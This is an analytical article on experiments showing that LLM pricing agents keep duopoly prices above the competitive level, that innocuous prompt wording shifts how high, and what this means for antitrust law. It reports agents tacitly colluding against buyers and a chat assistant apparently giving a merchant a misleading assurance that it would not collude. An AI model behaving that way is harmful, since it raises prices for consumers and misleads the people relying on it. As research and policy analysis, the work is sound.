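# How prompt wording changed prices in the Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer experiments on LLM pricing agents

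## Why the wording changed the prices

Algorithmic collusion occurs when the pricing software of competing firms keeps prices above the competitive level, even though nobody may have told it to collude. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested for it with agents based on GPT-4, a large language model (LLM). In each run of their main experiment, two agents set prices for competing firms in a simulated duopoly, a market with two sellers, for 300 periods. Besides the market data, an agent's only memory was the notes that it wrote each period and read in the next, which the researchers call plans and insights.

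The researchers varied only the opening paragraph of the agents' instructions, the prompt prefix. Both versions contain a shared text, P0, that tells the agent to maximise long-run profit. One version, P1, adds a reminder not to undermine profitability. The other, P2, instead encourages the agent to explore, even with risky or aggressive options, and mentions that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Neither mentions collusion.

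Under both prefixes, average prices were above the Nash price of about 1.47, at which neither firm can gain by changing its own price in a single period. Economists call such prices supracompetitive, whatever their cause. P2 agents charged about 1.69 on average, while P1 agents charged more, often close to the monopoly price of about 1.92, which maximises the two firms' joint profit.

Agents under both prefixes faced the same market, read the same kind of data and had the same goal of long-run profit, so the higher prices under P1 must come from the few phrases that set it apart from P2. Three explanations are worth testing. First, only P2 mentions that a price below the competitor's usually sells more, so P1 agents may have priced high because they lacked this information. Second, both kinds of agent may have had the same information, but the wording led P1 agents to focus more on the danger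 of a price war and P2 agents to focus more on undercutting. Third, P2's phrases about risk and exploration may have kept prices moving and so stopped them from settling at a high level.

### Knowing a fact and being reminded of it

Missing information might explain the gap. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) found that Q-learning agents, which learn prices by trial and error, can reach quite different prices when their designers give them the information that demand falls as price rises. Fish and colleagues therefore tested whether their own agents had this information. They asked fresh P1 and P2 agents, with no market history or notes, "Will pricing lower than your competitor typically lead to more product sold?" in place of the usual request for a price. Both kinds of agent answered yes in 20 samples out of 20.

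The test shows that the model already knew that pricing below a competitor increases sales. One P1 agent also used this fact in period 24, when it planned to price slightly below the competitor "to drive up the quantity sold". But P2's sentence could still have affected prices. The test question repeats that sentence almost word for word, so it gives the model the reminder that P1 lacks. The model's yes therefore doesn't show how much the fact influences an agent's prices without a reminder. A P2 agent reads the reminder again in each of its 300 periods, which may lead it to undercut more often even though the model already knows the fact.

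The closest thing to a direct test of reminders comes from a different market, a first-price auction, where the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. Fish and colleagues had pairs of agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same known sum to both. In a single auction, both bidders should bid the full value, which leaves them no profit. If both instead kept their bids near zero and each won half the time, each would average about half the item's value. The two prompt prefixes, A1 and A2, are identical except for one clause. A1 includes a reminder that lower bids lead to lower payments and so to higher profits for the winner, while A2 includes a reminder that higher bids make winning more likely. Over twelve runs with each prefix, A1 agents earned on average 0.115 of the item's value per auction and A2 agents 0.006. In the slides of a talk on *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*,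 Fish, Shorrer and Gonczarowski (2025) describe the prefixes as differing in "which fact to emphasize", since both facts hold in both settings.

It is very unlikely that either fact was new to the model, so a reminder can change outcomes without adding information. The information explanation then becomes a version of the attention explanation. But A1's clause mentions profits and A2's mentions only winning, just as P1 ends on profitability and P2 mentions the amount sold. Such a clause may serve more to suggest what counts as success than to point out a fact.

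### The arithmetic of a price war

Whether undercutting is a good idea depends on what the rival does next, and the formula that turns prices into sales in the simulated market puts numbers on this. With a unit cost of 1, a firm that charges p against a rival's price r wins the share

s = e^(4(2 − p)) / (e^(4(2 − p)) + e^(4(2 − r)) + 1)

of a potential 100 units, and earns 100 × s × (p − 1). The final 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither firm. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives from this formula the most profitable reply to a fixed rival price, which is the p that satisfies p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − s). Against a rival at the monopoly price, the reply comes to about 1.66.

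| Situation | Firm's price | Rival's price | Firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the monopoly price | 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.75 | 33.75 |
| The firm undercuts | 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.0 |
| Both at the Nash price | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |

The cut raises the firm's profit by about 7.4 in the period when it takes the rival by surprise. If the rival then returns to the Nash price for good, the firm loses about 11.5 in every later period, so one period of retaliation costs more than the cut gained. An agent that expects permanent retaliation should therefore keep the high price as long as it values next period's profit at more than about 39 per cent of this period's (7.4 divided by the sum of 7.4 and 11.5). If the rival does nothing, the firm can keep charging 1.66 and earn 41 a period indefinitely.

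Neither prefix mentions how the rival will react to a price cut, so the agent has to guess, and a few words could plausibly change its guess. P1's ban on actions that "undermine profitability" rules out a cut if the agent expects the rival to match it, but not if it expects the rival to keep its price unchanged.

### What the agents wrote, and what happened when the text changed

Fish and colleagues looked for such expectations in the plans that their agents wrote each period. They split the plans from all 42 runs into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mention a price war. Because some of these might come from an agent planning to start one, the researchers converted each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. They then measured whether it was closer to reference sentences such as "Avoid a price war" or to ones such as "Start a price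 war". The sentences about avoiding a price war were closer for 221 of the 239. The researchers validated this sorting on only 14 sentences, eight of which were the reference sentences. P1 runs produced about 60 per cent of the 221 sentences, compared with 49 per cent of all sentences. One P1 agent, in period 23, planned to avoid deep cuts because they might "potentially hurt industry profits", although its instructions mention only the user's profit.

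Only 221 such sentences appear in the agents' 25,200 sets of plans (two agents in each of 42 runs of 300 periods), so fewer than 1% of the sets can contain one. Fish and colleagues acknowledge the small number and respond in part with an implantation experiment, which tests whether text of this kind changes prices at all.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer returned to the start of each period from 2 to 13 in every run, replaced one agent's plans with a single sentence about the risk of a price war, erased its insights, and let it set the next price. Doing this with three different sentences, for each agent in turn, in all 42 runs gave 3,024 prices to compare with the originals. The price-war sentences raised the price by 0.039 on average, with a larger effect in P2 runs (0.058) than in P1 runs (0.020). Four sentences about undercutting, tested the same way in 4,032 trials, lowered it by 0.038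 on average, with a larger effect in P1 runs (0.050) than in P2 runs (0.025).

Fish and colleagues read the unequal effects as a sign of predisposition. They think P1 agents already lean towards avoiding price wars, so a sentence about avoiding them adds little, and P2 agents already lean towards undercutting. The results fit this reading rather well. Replacing an undercutting sentence with a price-war sentence raises the price by a similar amount under either prefix, 0.070 in P1 runs and 0.083 in P2 runs. With only the agents' own notes, the price was about 70 per cent of the way from the undercutting level to the price-war level in P1 runs, and about 30 per cent in P2 runs. A ceiling effect could also produce part of this pattern, since an agent that already prices high has less room to raise its price and more room to lower it.

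Erasing the insights complicates the comparison because it may itself move the price. Fish and colleagues reply that prices rose in one experiment and fell in the other, though the insights were erased in both. In a separate test with a single seller, they found that agents without insights still reached the monopoly price in all 12 runs, compared with 6 of 12 for agents that lost both plans and insights. However, they report no trial with a neutral sentence, which would have measured the effect of the erasure directly.

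The timing seems a more serious limit, because in periods 2 to 13 an agent has at most a dozen periods of market data, and a sentence of advice probably affects its price more than it would later. The main result is based on periods 251 to 300, when the agent has data from the last hundred periods. The effect is also small. At 0.039, it is less than a tenth of the 0.45 gap between the Nash and monopoly prices. Comparing only the next price cannot show whether the effect would grow as each agent responds to the other's slightly higher price, or fade.

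The attention explanation has some support from outside these experiments. If expectations about the rival hold prices up, prices should fall when the rival's prices are hidden. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, rebuilt this type of agent and found that in high-price markets it sometimes turned down a profitable undercut on the ground that the rival might lower its future prices. With full histories and visible rival prices, at least 96 per cent of the agents' notes concerned the opponent. When the researchers hid the rival's prices and summarised the history, that share fell to 3 to 6 per cent and prices fell substantially. They treat the notes as traces of behaviour, not as direct access to the model's computation. The GPT-4 plans are a good reason for the same caution, since their second most P1-heavy theme is reducing production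 costs, which a pricing agent cannot do.

### How rivals reacted

An expectation of retaliation can be right or wrong. To measure how agents actually reacted to each other, Fish and colleagues fitted a regression to the prices from periods 101 to 300:

price now = a constant for each firm and run + γ × own last price + δ × competitor's last price + error

The coefficient on the competitor's price, δ, was 0.103 under P1 and 0.022 under P2. The coefficient on the agent's own price, γ, was 0.484 under P1 and 0.280 under P2. When a rival cut its price by ten cents, a P1 agent cut its own by about one cent in the next period, while a P2 agent hardly changed its price. Part of the P1 agent's response carried over into later periods. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a reward-and-punishment scheme that is steeper and longer-lasting under P1.

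The evidence that the reaction is steeper under P1 is weak. Given the standard errors (0.046 and 0.013 for the competitor's price, 0.102 and 0.083 for the agent's own), neither difference between the prefixes is significant at the 5 per cent level, and in Garra's rerun with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, the reaction was stronger under P2. More importantly, the punishment is mild. If the P1 coefficients are taken at face value and one firm cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.66 and stays there, the rival would settle at about 1.87 and the firm would earn about 39 a period, more than the 33.75 it gave up. In runs that paired a P1 agent with a P2 agent, the P2 agent likewise charged less and earned more.

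Judging by these figures, P1 agents were avoiding price wars that their rivals would not have fought very hard, though rivals may react more strongly to a large cut than to small everyday price movements. The agents' expectation of retaliation therefore seems more likely to come from the wording, or from something in the model's training that the wording brings out, than from learning in the market that undercutting is unprofitable.

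### Exploration

The lower own-price coefficient under P2 is also relevant to the exploration phrases, because it means that a P2 agent's price was less closely related to its previous price. The content of the plans is consistent with this. Fish and colleagues sorted all 88,419 sentences into 20 clusters by meaning, had GPT-4o label each cluster, and ranked the clusters by how strongly they lean towards one prefix. The cluster at the P1 end is labelled "Maintain pricing within profitable range", and the one at the P2 end "Continue undercutting competitor's price". The three clusters closest to the P2 end after that one concern experiments with pricing, tests of higher prices, and occasional overpricing, so P2 agents tested prices in both directions. The next cluster is labelled "Avoid aggressive pricing; impacts profits", which is hard to reconcile with the view that P2 agents simply undercut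 their competitors.

The agents also kept testing prices late in the runs. One P2 agent planned a "deep-cut" discount round in period 270, which is among the periods the researchers use to calculate average prices, whereas a P1 agent in period 291 planned to try prices within a range of only about 1 per cent.

Testing different prices does not by itself lower the average if agents test higher prices as well as lower ones. For exploration to explain the lower prices, it would need some further effect, such as keeping high prices from lasting long enough for the two firms to settle on them. The auction results are evidence against exploration as the main cause. Prompts A1 and A2 contain the same invitation to "risky or aggressive options" and the same advice against locking in early, yet A1 agents often bid well below the item's value and A2 agents did not.

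### An instruction to prefer early profit

Fish and colleagues tried one more pricing prefix, P3, at the suggestion of the economist Joe Harrington. It keeps P2's closing sentences but changes the goal from long-run profit to profit over many periods, and adds that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". An agent that gives less weight to the future should be less deterred by the threat of retaliation and undercut more readily. The average price in twelve runs was 1.685, almost the same as the 1.689 under P2.

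A P3 agent was 1.7 times as likely as a P2 agent to discuss price wars in a set of plans, and 1.8 times as likely to express concern about them. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, led the agents to dwell on it, and that this offset the effect of discounting.

The unchanged price may have a simpler explanation. P3 gives no discount rate, and by the arithmetic above, an agent that expects lasting retaliation has reason to cut its price only if it discounts the next period by more than about 60 per cent. A mild preference for early profit should therefore not change its price. The mentions of price wars are harder to explain this way, because P3 agents wrote about price wars at least as often as P1 agents did but priced like P2 agents. Evidently, more mention of price wars is not enough to produce P1's prices while P2's phrases on exploring and undercutting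 remain in the prompt.

### Several phrases changed at once

P3 changed the goal that P1 and P2 share, not the phrases that distinguish them. P1 repeats the profit goal and forbids actions that undermine it. P2 invites risky or aggressive options, mentions that pricing below the competitor sells more, and advises against locking in early. Any one of these phrases might produce the whole effect, or two might matter only in combination. Fish and colleagues report no duopoly runs that add or remove the phrases one at a time. They don't need such runs to conclude that innocuous-looking phrases can matter, but they would need them to explain why.

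They also do not report a duopoly run with P0 alone, although they used P0 with a single seller when they chose their model. Without that baseline, it is unclear whether P1 raises prices above the level that a bare instruction to maximise profit would produce, or whether P2 lowers them below it. P1's added words would be the likely cause under the price-war account, and P2's would be under the undercutting and exploration accounts.

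The example prompts in the paper's appendix use another wording. It includes P2's invitation to risky options but replaces the remark about undercutting with an instruction to watch the competitor's pricing and respond profitably. The longer of the two examples includes nine periods of market data, in which the firms try prices from 1.50 to 3.75 and then both charge 1.80, earning about 32.7 each. Nine periods from a single run are weak evidence, but they show that an agent can price well above the Nash level when its prompt has the invitation to risky options and lacks the undercutting remark.

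## Whether the effect holds for other models and wordings

The GPT-4 experiment supports the claims that LLM agents price above the Nash level and that how far above depends on the prompt's wording. Only one of these might hold for another model, which could price high under any wording, or respond strongly to wording while its prices stay near or below Nash. In tests so far, agents usually price lower when their instructions mention that lower prices sell more, which suggests that the direction of the wording effect is fairly general. The size of the effect, and whether prices exceed the Nash level at all, depend on the model and the market.

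### High prices with GPT-5.2

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets with GPT-5.2 set to high reasoning effort. The average price was 1.79, the median price was 1.72, and the average profit was 27.19 per firm. On a price index that runs from 0 at the Nash level to 1 at the monopoly level, this is about 0.71 for the average price and 0.56 for the median. The profit index, which measures average profit in the same way, was about 0.43. GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than GPT-4, still priced well above the Nash level.

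The profit index is low for such prices. If both firms had charged 1.79 in every period, each would have earned about 32.5, giving a profit index of 0.89. Prices must therefore have varied considerably between the two firms, between runs or over time, and the agents were less coordinated than the average price suggests.

All 21 GPT-5.2 runs used P1, so they support the finding of high prices but don't test whether the wording changes them. Fish and colleagues write that their main results "continue to hold" with GPT-5.2, but without P2 runs this can apply only to the high prices. Comparing GPT-5.2's 1.79 with the 1.689 that GPT-4 agents averaged under P2 doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the model differs too.

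### The case for a general effect

Garra's rerun with DeepSeek-V3.1 is the closest test of the second claim on another model. Garra kept the original prefixes, market and memory notes, and did 21 runs with each prefix. Prices and profits were again higher under P1, and gaps this large would be very unlikely if the prefix made no difference (p = 0.00006 for prices and p = 0.00005 for profits).

P1 also led to higher prices than P2 in a smaller experiment with GPT-4o. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) adapted both prompts in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* and ran three 300-period markets with each. In the last 20 periods, the agents priced near the monopoly level under P1 and modestly above the Nash level under P2.

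These tests have the same weakness as the original, because P1 and P2 differ in several phrases at once. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, made a smaller change. Both of their prompts ask the agent to maximise long-run cumulative profit, but Prompt B adds one sentence reminding the agent that a lower price may increase sales by attracting the competitor's customers. This sentence is close to P2's remark about undercutting, but Prompt B leaves out the phrases on risk and exploration. The agents were also simpler. They saw only the last period's prices and their own cumulative profit, and they kept no notes.

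Lee and Park tried nine models in two-firm markets, with three to five runs per prompt. The average profit index was higher without the reminder for all nine. If the reminder had no effect, the chance of all nine differing in the same direction would be 1 in 256. That figure assumes the models are independent, which isn't quite true because three belong to the Qwen family and two to the Claude family, but a fluke still seems unlikely. The result also suggests that a reminder about undercutting can lower profits without any phrase about exploration, which P1 and P2 could not show.

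### Three firms and three runs

Lee and Park's results from three-firm markets look like evidence against a general effect. They ran eight of the models there, three times per prompt, and found no significant difference in any of the three proprietary ones (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5). Haiku earned more with the reminder than without it. The difference was significant only in two small open models, Llama-3.1 8B (p = 0.010) and Qwen-2.5 7B (p = 0.044), and neither result is significant after the usual correction for testing eight models, which lowers the threshold to about 0.006.

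It would be easy to conclude that stronger models ignore the wording, but three runs cannot show that. GPT-5's profit index averaged 0.384 under Prompt A, with a standard deviation of 0.45 between runs, and 0.157 under Prompt B, with a standard deviation of 0.07. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the 5 per cent level, an experiment needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45² + 0.07²) / (0.384 − 0.157)² ≈ 32

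runs per prompt. With three runs and this much variation, the difference would have had to exceed about 1.1 to count as significant, which is more than the whole distance from Nash to monopoly. The estimate of 32 is itself rough, because a standard deviation from three runs is unreliable. In the two-firm market GPT-5 varied much less, and the same formula gives about seven runs per prompt. Lee and Park had five.

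Their two-firm profit scale needs a correction, but this does not change which prompt scores higher. They put each firm's profit at 0.183 at the Nash price and 0.316 at the monopoly price, in a market with one potential unit of demand. The correct figures for the market they describe are 0.223 and 0.338. They appear to have put the right prices into a demand formula that omits the price-sensitivity parameter. The table shows the profit indices of the three proprietary models, with the two-firm figures recalculated on the corrected scale.

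| Model | Two firms, no reminder | Two firms, reminder | Three firms, no reminder | Three firms, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.49 | −0.32 | 0.02 | 0.35 |

Haiku's reversal in the three-firm market is probably noise. Its index varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 0.43 with the reminder), and in the two-firm market Haiku had the largest fall of the three models.

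### What depends on the model

Several of these tests support the first claim less well than the second. With DeepSeek-V3.1, 16 of Garra's 21 P1 runs ended above the Nash price, but only 6 of the 21 P2 runs did, and the P2 average was below Nash. Whether this model usually set supracompetitive prices therefore depended on the wording. On the corrected scale, none of Lee and Park's six open models earned more than the Nash profit on average in two-firm markets, under either prompt. Llama-3.1 8B mostly priced below cost when it had the reminder.

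Training can also change how much a wording matters. Lu and colleagues retrained GPT-4o on solved examples from simple economic games to make two variants, a self-interested one that maximises its own payoff and a moral one that also considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does. The gap between the prefixes was largest for the original GPT-4o, smaller for the self-interested variant and smallest for the moral one. Under P2, the self-interested agents' prices scattered around the Nash level, and the moral agents' prices were often slightly below it. The ranking is tentative because there were only three runs per prefix, but all three versions have the same underlying model, so any real difference between them would have to come from the retraining.

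The agents' reactions to each other also differ between models. With DeepSeek-V3.1, Garra estimated the response to the competitor's last price at 0.077 under P1 and 0.165 under P2, whereas with GPT-4 the response was larger under P1. The DeepSeek difference is not significant at the 5 per cent level, given standard errors of 0.034 and 0.040, but the response was also larger under P2 in the first 150 periods, when prices were still moving (0.526 against 0.329).

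The DeepSeek agents' writing was closer to the GPT-4 pattern. About 73 per cent of their sentences about avoiding a price war came from P1 runs, while about 70 per cent of those about starting or escalating one came from P2 runs. P1 agents again wrote more about avoiding price wars and charged more, but they did not punish price cuts more strongly than P2 agents did. Garra ran no implantation experiment, so it is unclear whether these sentences affected DeepSeek's prices.

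### Time horizons and differences between firms

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, changed the agents' goal. Their prompt gives each agent a discount factor, the weight to put on next period's profit relative to this period's. Their main agents use a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters. A run stops once the two prices have stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

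In ten runs each, two patient agents with a discount factor of 0.95 settled at an average price of 1.80, and two myopic agents with a discount factor of 0 settled at 1.47, the Nash price. By comparison, P3 had almost no effect on GPT-4 agents. This may be because P3 gives no number, while 0.95 and 0 are far above and below the threshold of about 0.39 at which lasting retaliation starts to deter a price cut.

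This experiment shows that text can control prices, but not that innocuous phrases do. A myopic agent that prices at the Nash level is following its instructions, whereas P1 and P2 set the same goal and still lead to different prices.

Differences between the firms can also affect prices. When Keppo and colleagues paired a patient agent with a myopic one, the average price fell to 1.62. When one of two patient agents could not see its rival's past prices, it fell to 1.58. Prices did not settle within 1,000 periods when an LLM agent was paired with a Q-learning agent, but pairing a larger model with a smaller one hardly lowered prices (1.78). Most tests of P1 and P2 give both firms the same model and prefix, so they may overstate the prices that firms would reach if each chose its own.

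The number of firms has a less regular effect. Three patient agents reached 2.00, about the monopoly price for three firms, while four reached 1.63 and five averaged 1.51 without settling. The Nash price falls as firms enter, to about 1.31 with five, so the five-firm average is about 15 per cent above the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues put it only 3 per cent above because they compare all these prices with the two-firm Nash price. A third firm does not always help the agents. In Lee and Park's markets, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average profit index fell from about 0.79 with two firms to 0.36 with three.

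GPT-5-mini set more extreme prices in five runs per condition. Two patient agents averaged 2.31, far above the monopoly price of 1.92, and two myopic agents averaged 1.05, close to the unit cost of 1. At 2.31 each firm earns about 24 a period, barely more than the 22.3 it would earn at the Nash price. At 1.05 each earns about 2, although either could immediately earn about 8 by raising its own price to 1.33. This model's high prices reflect poor pricing as much as successful collusion.

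*EconEvals* (2025), a follow-up by Fish and other researchers, adapts the GPT-4 pricing set-up to score several models on how collusive they are and, separately, on how well they find the most profitable price without a competitor. Long runs with several agents are expensive, so the collusion test is small and its results are preliminary.

### The same prompt in two languages

In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the same pricing prompt in English and in Portuguese, a change of wording meant to keep the content the same. Their market has a different demand formula, with a Nash price of 6 and a monopoly price of 8. The two firms' median prices were 6.80 and 6.20 in English, and 7.10 and 7.00 in Portuguese.

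Profits differed more clearly between the two languages. Under the paper's demand formula, each firm earns 3,200 a period at the Nash price and 3,600 at the monopoly price. The English-language agents averaged about 3,180, slightly less than the Nash profit, because their prices fluctuated. The Portuguese-language agents averaged about 3,490.

Neves and Bussmann also added a sentence that encouraged agents "to actively explore your price to obtain more profit". Both firms' median prices rose to 7.30 in English and 8.30 in Portuguese, the latter above the monopoly level. This counts against one reading of P2, that encouraging agents to explore is enough to lower prices. The added sentence mentions profit where P2 mentions sales, and that difference may matter more than the encouragement to explore.

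This is weak evidence, though, because the researchers chose representative runs to report and didn't test whether the two languages differ by more than chance. They call for further work to separate the model's effect from random variation.

### Warnings and penalties

If wording can raise prices, it might also lower them. Garra tested one wording intended to lower them and two changes to the market, with seven DeepSeek-V3.1 runs for each prefix and treatment.

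The first treatment changed only the prompt's wording, adding a warning that a regulator monitors the market and that sustained high prices "may trigger intervention or penalties". No penalty ever followed. The second treatment deducted expected damages from each firm's profit without telling the agents why. The deduction was the probability of detection, which rose when average prices stayed high, multiplied by a running total of the firm's past overcharges. If both firms held the monopoly price, the deduction would eventually reach about 16 a period and leave each with a profit of about 17, less than the 22.3 they would earn at the Nash price. In the third treatment, another firm entered and set its price at random between about 1.43 and 1.52 each period.

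| Treatment | Price index, P1 | Price index, P2 | p-value of the price gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.569 | −0.166 | 0.01 |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.242 | −0.044 | 0.25 |
| Expected damages | 0.080 | −0.091 | 0.48 |
| Random entrant | −0.367 | −0.571 | 0.09 |

The row for the entrant uses separate benchmarks because a third firm lowers the Nash price to about 1.39 and the monopoly price to about 1.56. Part of the entrant's effect is ordinary competition from another seller.

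The warning more than halved the P1 index, but six of the seven P1 runs still ended above the Nash price. The gap between P1 and P2 is no longer significant under any of the three treatments, but the treatments may not have removed it, since a moderate gap could easily go undetected with seven runs. Judging by the reported p-values, the narrowing of the gap is also not significant for either the warning or the damages.

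Keppo and colleagues found a much larger effect when they told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion but didn't tell them how. The average price of two patient agents fell from 2.31 to 1.04.

An instruction to avoid collusion restricts what the agent may do, while Garra's warning keeps the goal of long-run profit and adds a risk to weigh against it. The agents may also have come to treat that risk as remote, since they could see from up to 100 periods of data that high prices had not harmed them.

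The two studies also used different models. GPT-5-mini's prices had already swung between extremes when only the discount factor changed, so their fall to near cost may reflect the model more than the instruction. Avoiding collusion does not require pricing near cost, because a firm that competes normally would charge about 1.47, the Nash level. The same instruction had a milder effect when one of the two agents could not see its rival's past prices. In that case the agents averaged 1.44, close to the Nash level. Neither study tried the other's sentence on its own model, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the wording and how much from the model.

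## What the finding means for firms and for auditors

Fish and colleagues close their paper with the example of a merchant who does not intend to price noncompetitively and asks an LLM whether it might collude before letting it set prices. When the researchers put this question to GPT-4 through ChatGPT in October 2024, the reply began "No, I won't help you collude with other sellers or form a cartel". Several merchants could each get this assurance, give the model an ordinary instruction such as P1, and still charge supracompetitive prices.

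Fish and colleagues see the mismatch as sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to tell users what they want to hear. There may be a simpler explanation. The question was about colluding with other sellers, but the agents in the experiment never contacted one another and only saw each other's prices. The reply could be accurate without helping the merchant predict prices. It also came from a chat assistant with no market data or notes, not from the agent that would set the prices.

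### Who answers for the price

Competition law mostly prohibits agreements between firms, and a high price is not an offence by itself. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires a "meeting of the minds". Two merchants who each write P1 for their own agent have not made an agreement, and may not even know that the other uses an LLM. Fish and colleagues quote a 2020 warning by the economist Timo Klein that collusion of this kind "may be very difficult to prosecute", since firms may not know what strategy their algorithm has learned.

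Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Department of Justice, doesn't accept ignorance as an excuse. In a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, he warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance" and that a serious compliance programme needs people who understand how the pricing technology works. In his view, intent lies in the human decision to rely on a system, whoever wrote its code. A lawyer's approval doesn't protect a defendant either, because prosecutors have to prove only that the conduct was intentional, not that the defendant knew it was a crime.

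Under these remarks, a firm is responsible for its agent's actions, but an agreement is still required. In Glad's example, two competitors feed non-public data into the same model, each understanding that its data will shape the prices recommended to the other. P1 agents, by contrast, see only the rival's prices and their own firm's results. Glad also points out that most AI providers train on user inputs by default, so a shared model could pass confidential data from one firm to another. Fish and colleagues used a service that excludes their queries from training, so this could not have caused the high prices in their experiment.

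Recent cases take the same approach. The Justice Department's 2025 settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, restricts the use of competitors' recent data but leaves algorithmic pricing itself lawful. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City hotels that used the same pricing platform. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the court relied on allegations that the hotels gave the platform current non-public data, understood that their competitors did the same, and nearly always followed its recommendations. Two firms that independently use P1 do not pool data or have any such understanding.

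### The new statutes and P1

California's law goes further than federal law but probably doesn't cover P1. Its rules on pricing algorithms took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb explains in *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026). They apply to a "common pricing algorithm", which the statute, as quoted by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, defines as any methodology that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. Two sellers who run P1 on GPT-4 might be using such an algorithm, since both agents read the competitor's prices. It is unclear whether the "methodology" would be the model, which many firms use, or the whole agent, including a prompt that only one firm uses.

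The answer may not matter much for P1. Section 16729 of California's Business and Professions Code prohibits using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone else to adopt the algorithm's prices, and a merchant using P1 does neither. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025), lawmakers dropped an earlier proposal to ban algorithms that rely on competitors' non-public data, which P1 agents don't use anyway.

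A change in California's pleading rules may matter more to these merchants. Plaintiffs there now need only plead facts that make a conspiracy plausible, while plaintiffs in federal court generally have to plead facts that exclude independent action. Merchants whose agents set similar high prices could therefore find it harder to get a California case dismissed early, even if they would eventually win.

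New York comes closer to removing the need to prove an agreement, but only for housing. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2025), the state's new section 340-b treats certain uses of rent-setting algorithms as an unlawful agreement if the landlord acts "knowingly or with reckless disregard". Connecticut's statute also covers only rental housing, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), another law firm. A federal bill, the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025, was still in committee when the law firm Skadden published *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* in January 2026. The bill would presume an agreement when companies share competitively sensitive information through a pricing algorithm, but P1 agents share no such information.

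European Union law has a wider reach because Article 101 of its founding treaty covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so enforcers can act on an exchange of sensitive information without proving an agreement. Crofts (2026) reported in *Pricing algorithms throwing up 'red flags' in EU scrutiny, McCallum says* that Linsey McCallum, the acting head of the EU's competition department, stressed this wider reach in March 2026 and mentioned a large review of pricing algorithms already under way. In the Eturas case, summarised in a Mondaq article, a shared IT system was enough for a breach without any explicit agreement.

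P1 agents share no system of that kind. According to an analysis on the legal site Lexgo, purely parallel conduct is not itself unlawful, but it is hard to distinguish from illegal price signalling when AI agents are involved. An agent that merely declines to undercut its rival seems to act lawfully, but one that briefly raises its price to invite the rival to follow would be harder to classify.

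In the United Kingdom, the main prohibition also requires an agreement or concerted practice. But the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says in *AI and collusion* (2026) that it may be able to use a market investigation to remedy problems caused by coordination without showing that the firms reached any understanding. Of the powers discussed here, this one fits P1 best, because it addresses how a market works and does not require a firm to have broken the law. The CMA's investigation of three hotel chains, announced in March 2026, is of the more familiar kind. According to Conventus Law, it concerns suspected sharing of sensitive information through a data provider.

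### Rules about the wording

If the law has trouble dealing with the prices that agents set, it might regulate their prompts instead. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025), both software engineers, propose that firms disclose the prompts of their pricing agents and that US regulators clarify when similar prompts create legal risk. They base this partly on a small test in which two Gemini agents chose how much to produce of two products over ten rounds. Agents given a prompt about outperforming the rival had partly specialised in different products by round five, while agents given a neutral prompt about efficiency had each taken over one product after two rounds. Jain and Kiran report no repeated runs, so the difference could be chance, and no competitive benchmark, so it is unclear how far the split raised prices.

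A list of banned phrases would have trouble catching P1, which doesn't mention competitors, let alone matching their prices or avoiding a price war. It would be more likely to flag P2, which refers to the competitor and to "risky or aggressive options", even though P2 led to lower prices.

A harmless intent doesn't predict the price either. A merchant might add P1's last clause just to stop the agent from selling at a loss, and GPT-4 would then often set prices near the monopoly level.

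A regulator could instead require a sentence like P2's reminder that undercutting increases sales volume, but the same sentence could leave prices high with one model and not with another. GPT-4 agents given P2 still priced about halfway between the Nash and monopoly levels, while the DeepSeek-V3.1 agents that Garra tested with P2 averaged below the Nash price.

Prompts are more useful as evidence. Glad notes that every query to an LLM pricing assistant leaves a log, so investigators could recover an instruction to follow a rival's price. They could also recover the wordings a firm tried and rejected. If a firm compared P1 with P2 and kept P1 because it brought prices close to the monopoly level, the logs would show that the firm knew what it was choosing, though it would still have made that choice alone.

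Publishing prompts carries its own risks. Fish and colleagues cite advice from the law firm Winston & Strawn that companies should not publish information about their pricing algorithms, because regulators or plaintiffs could treat this as communication with competitors. A public prompt would also help rivals predict how an agent will react. Disclosing prompts confidentially to a regulator would avoid both problems.

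### Guidance that nobody wrote

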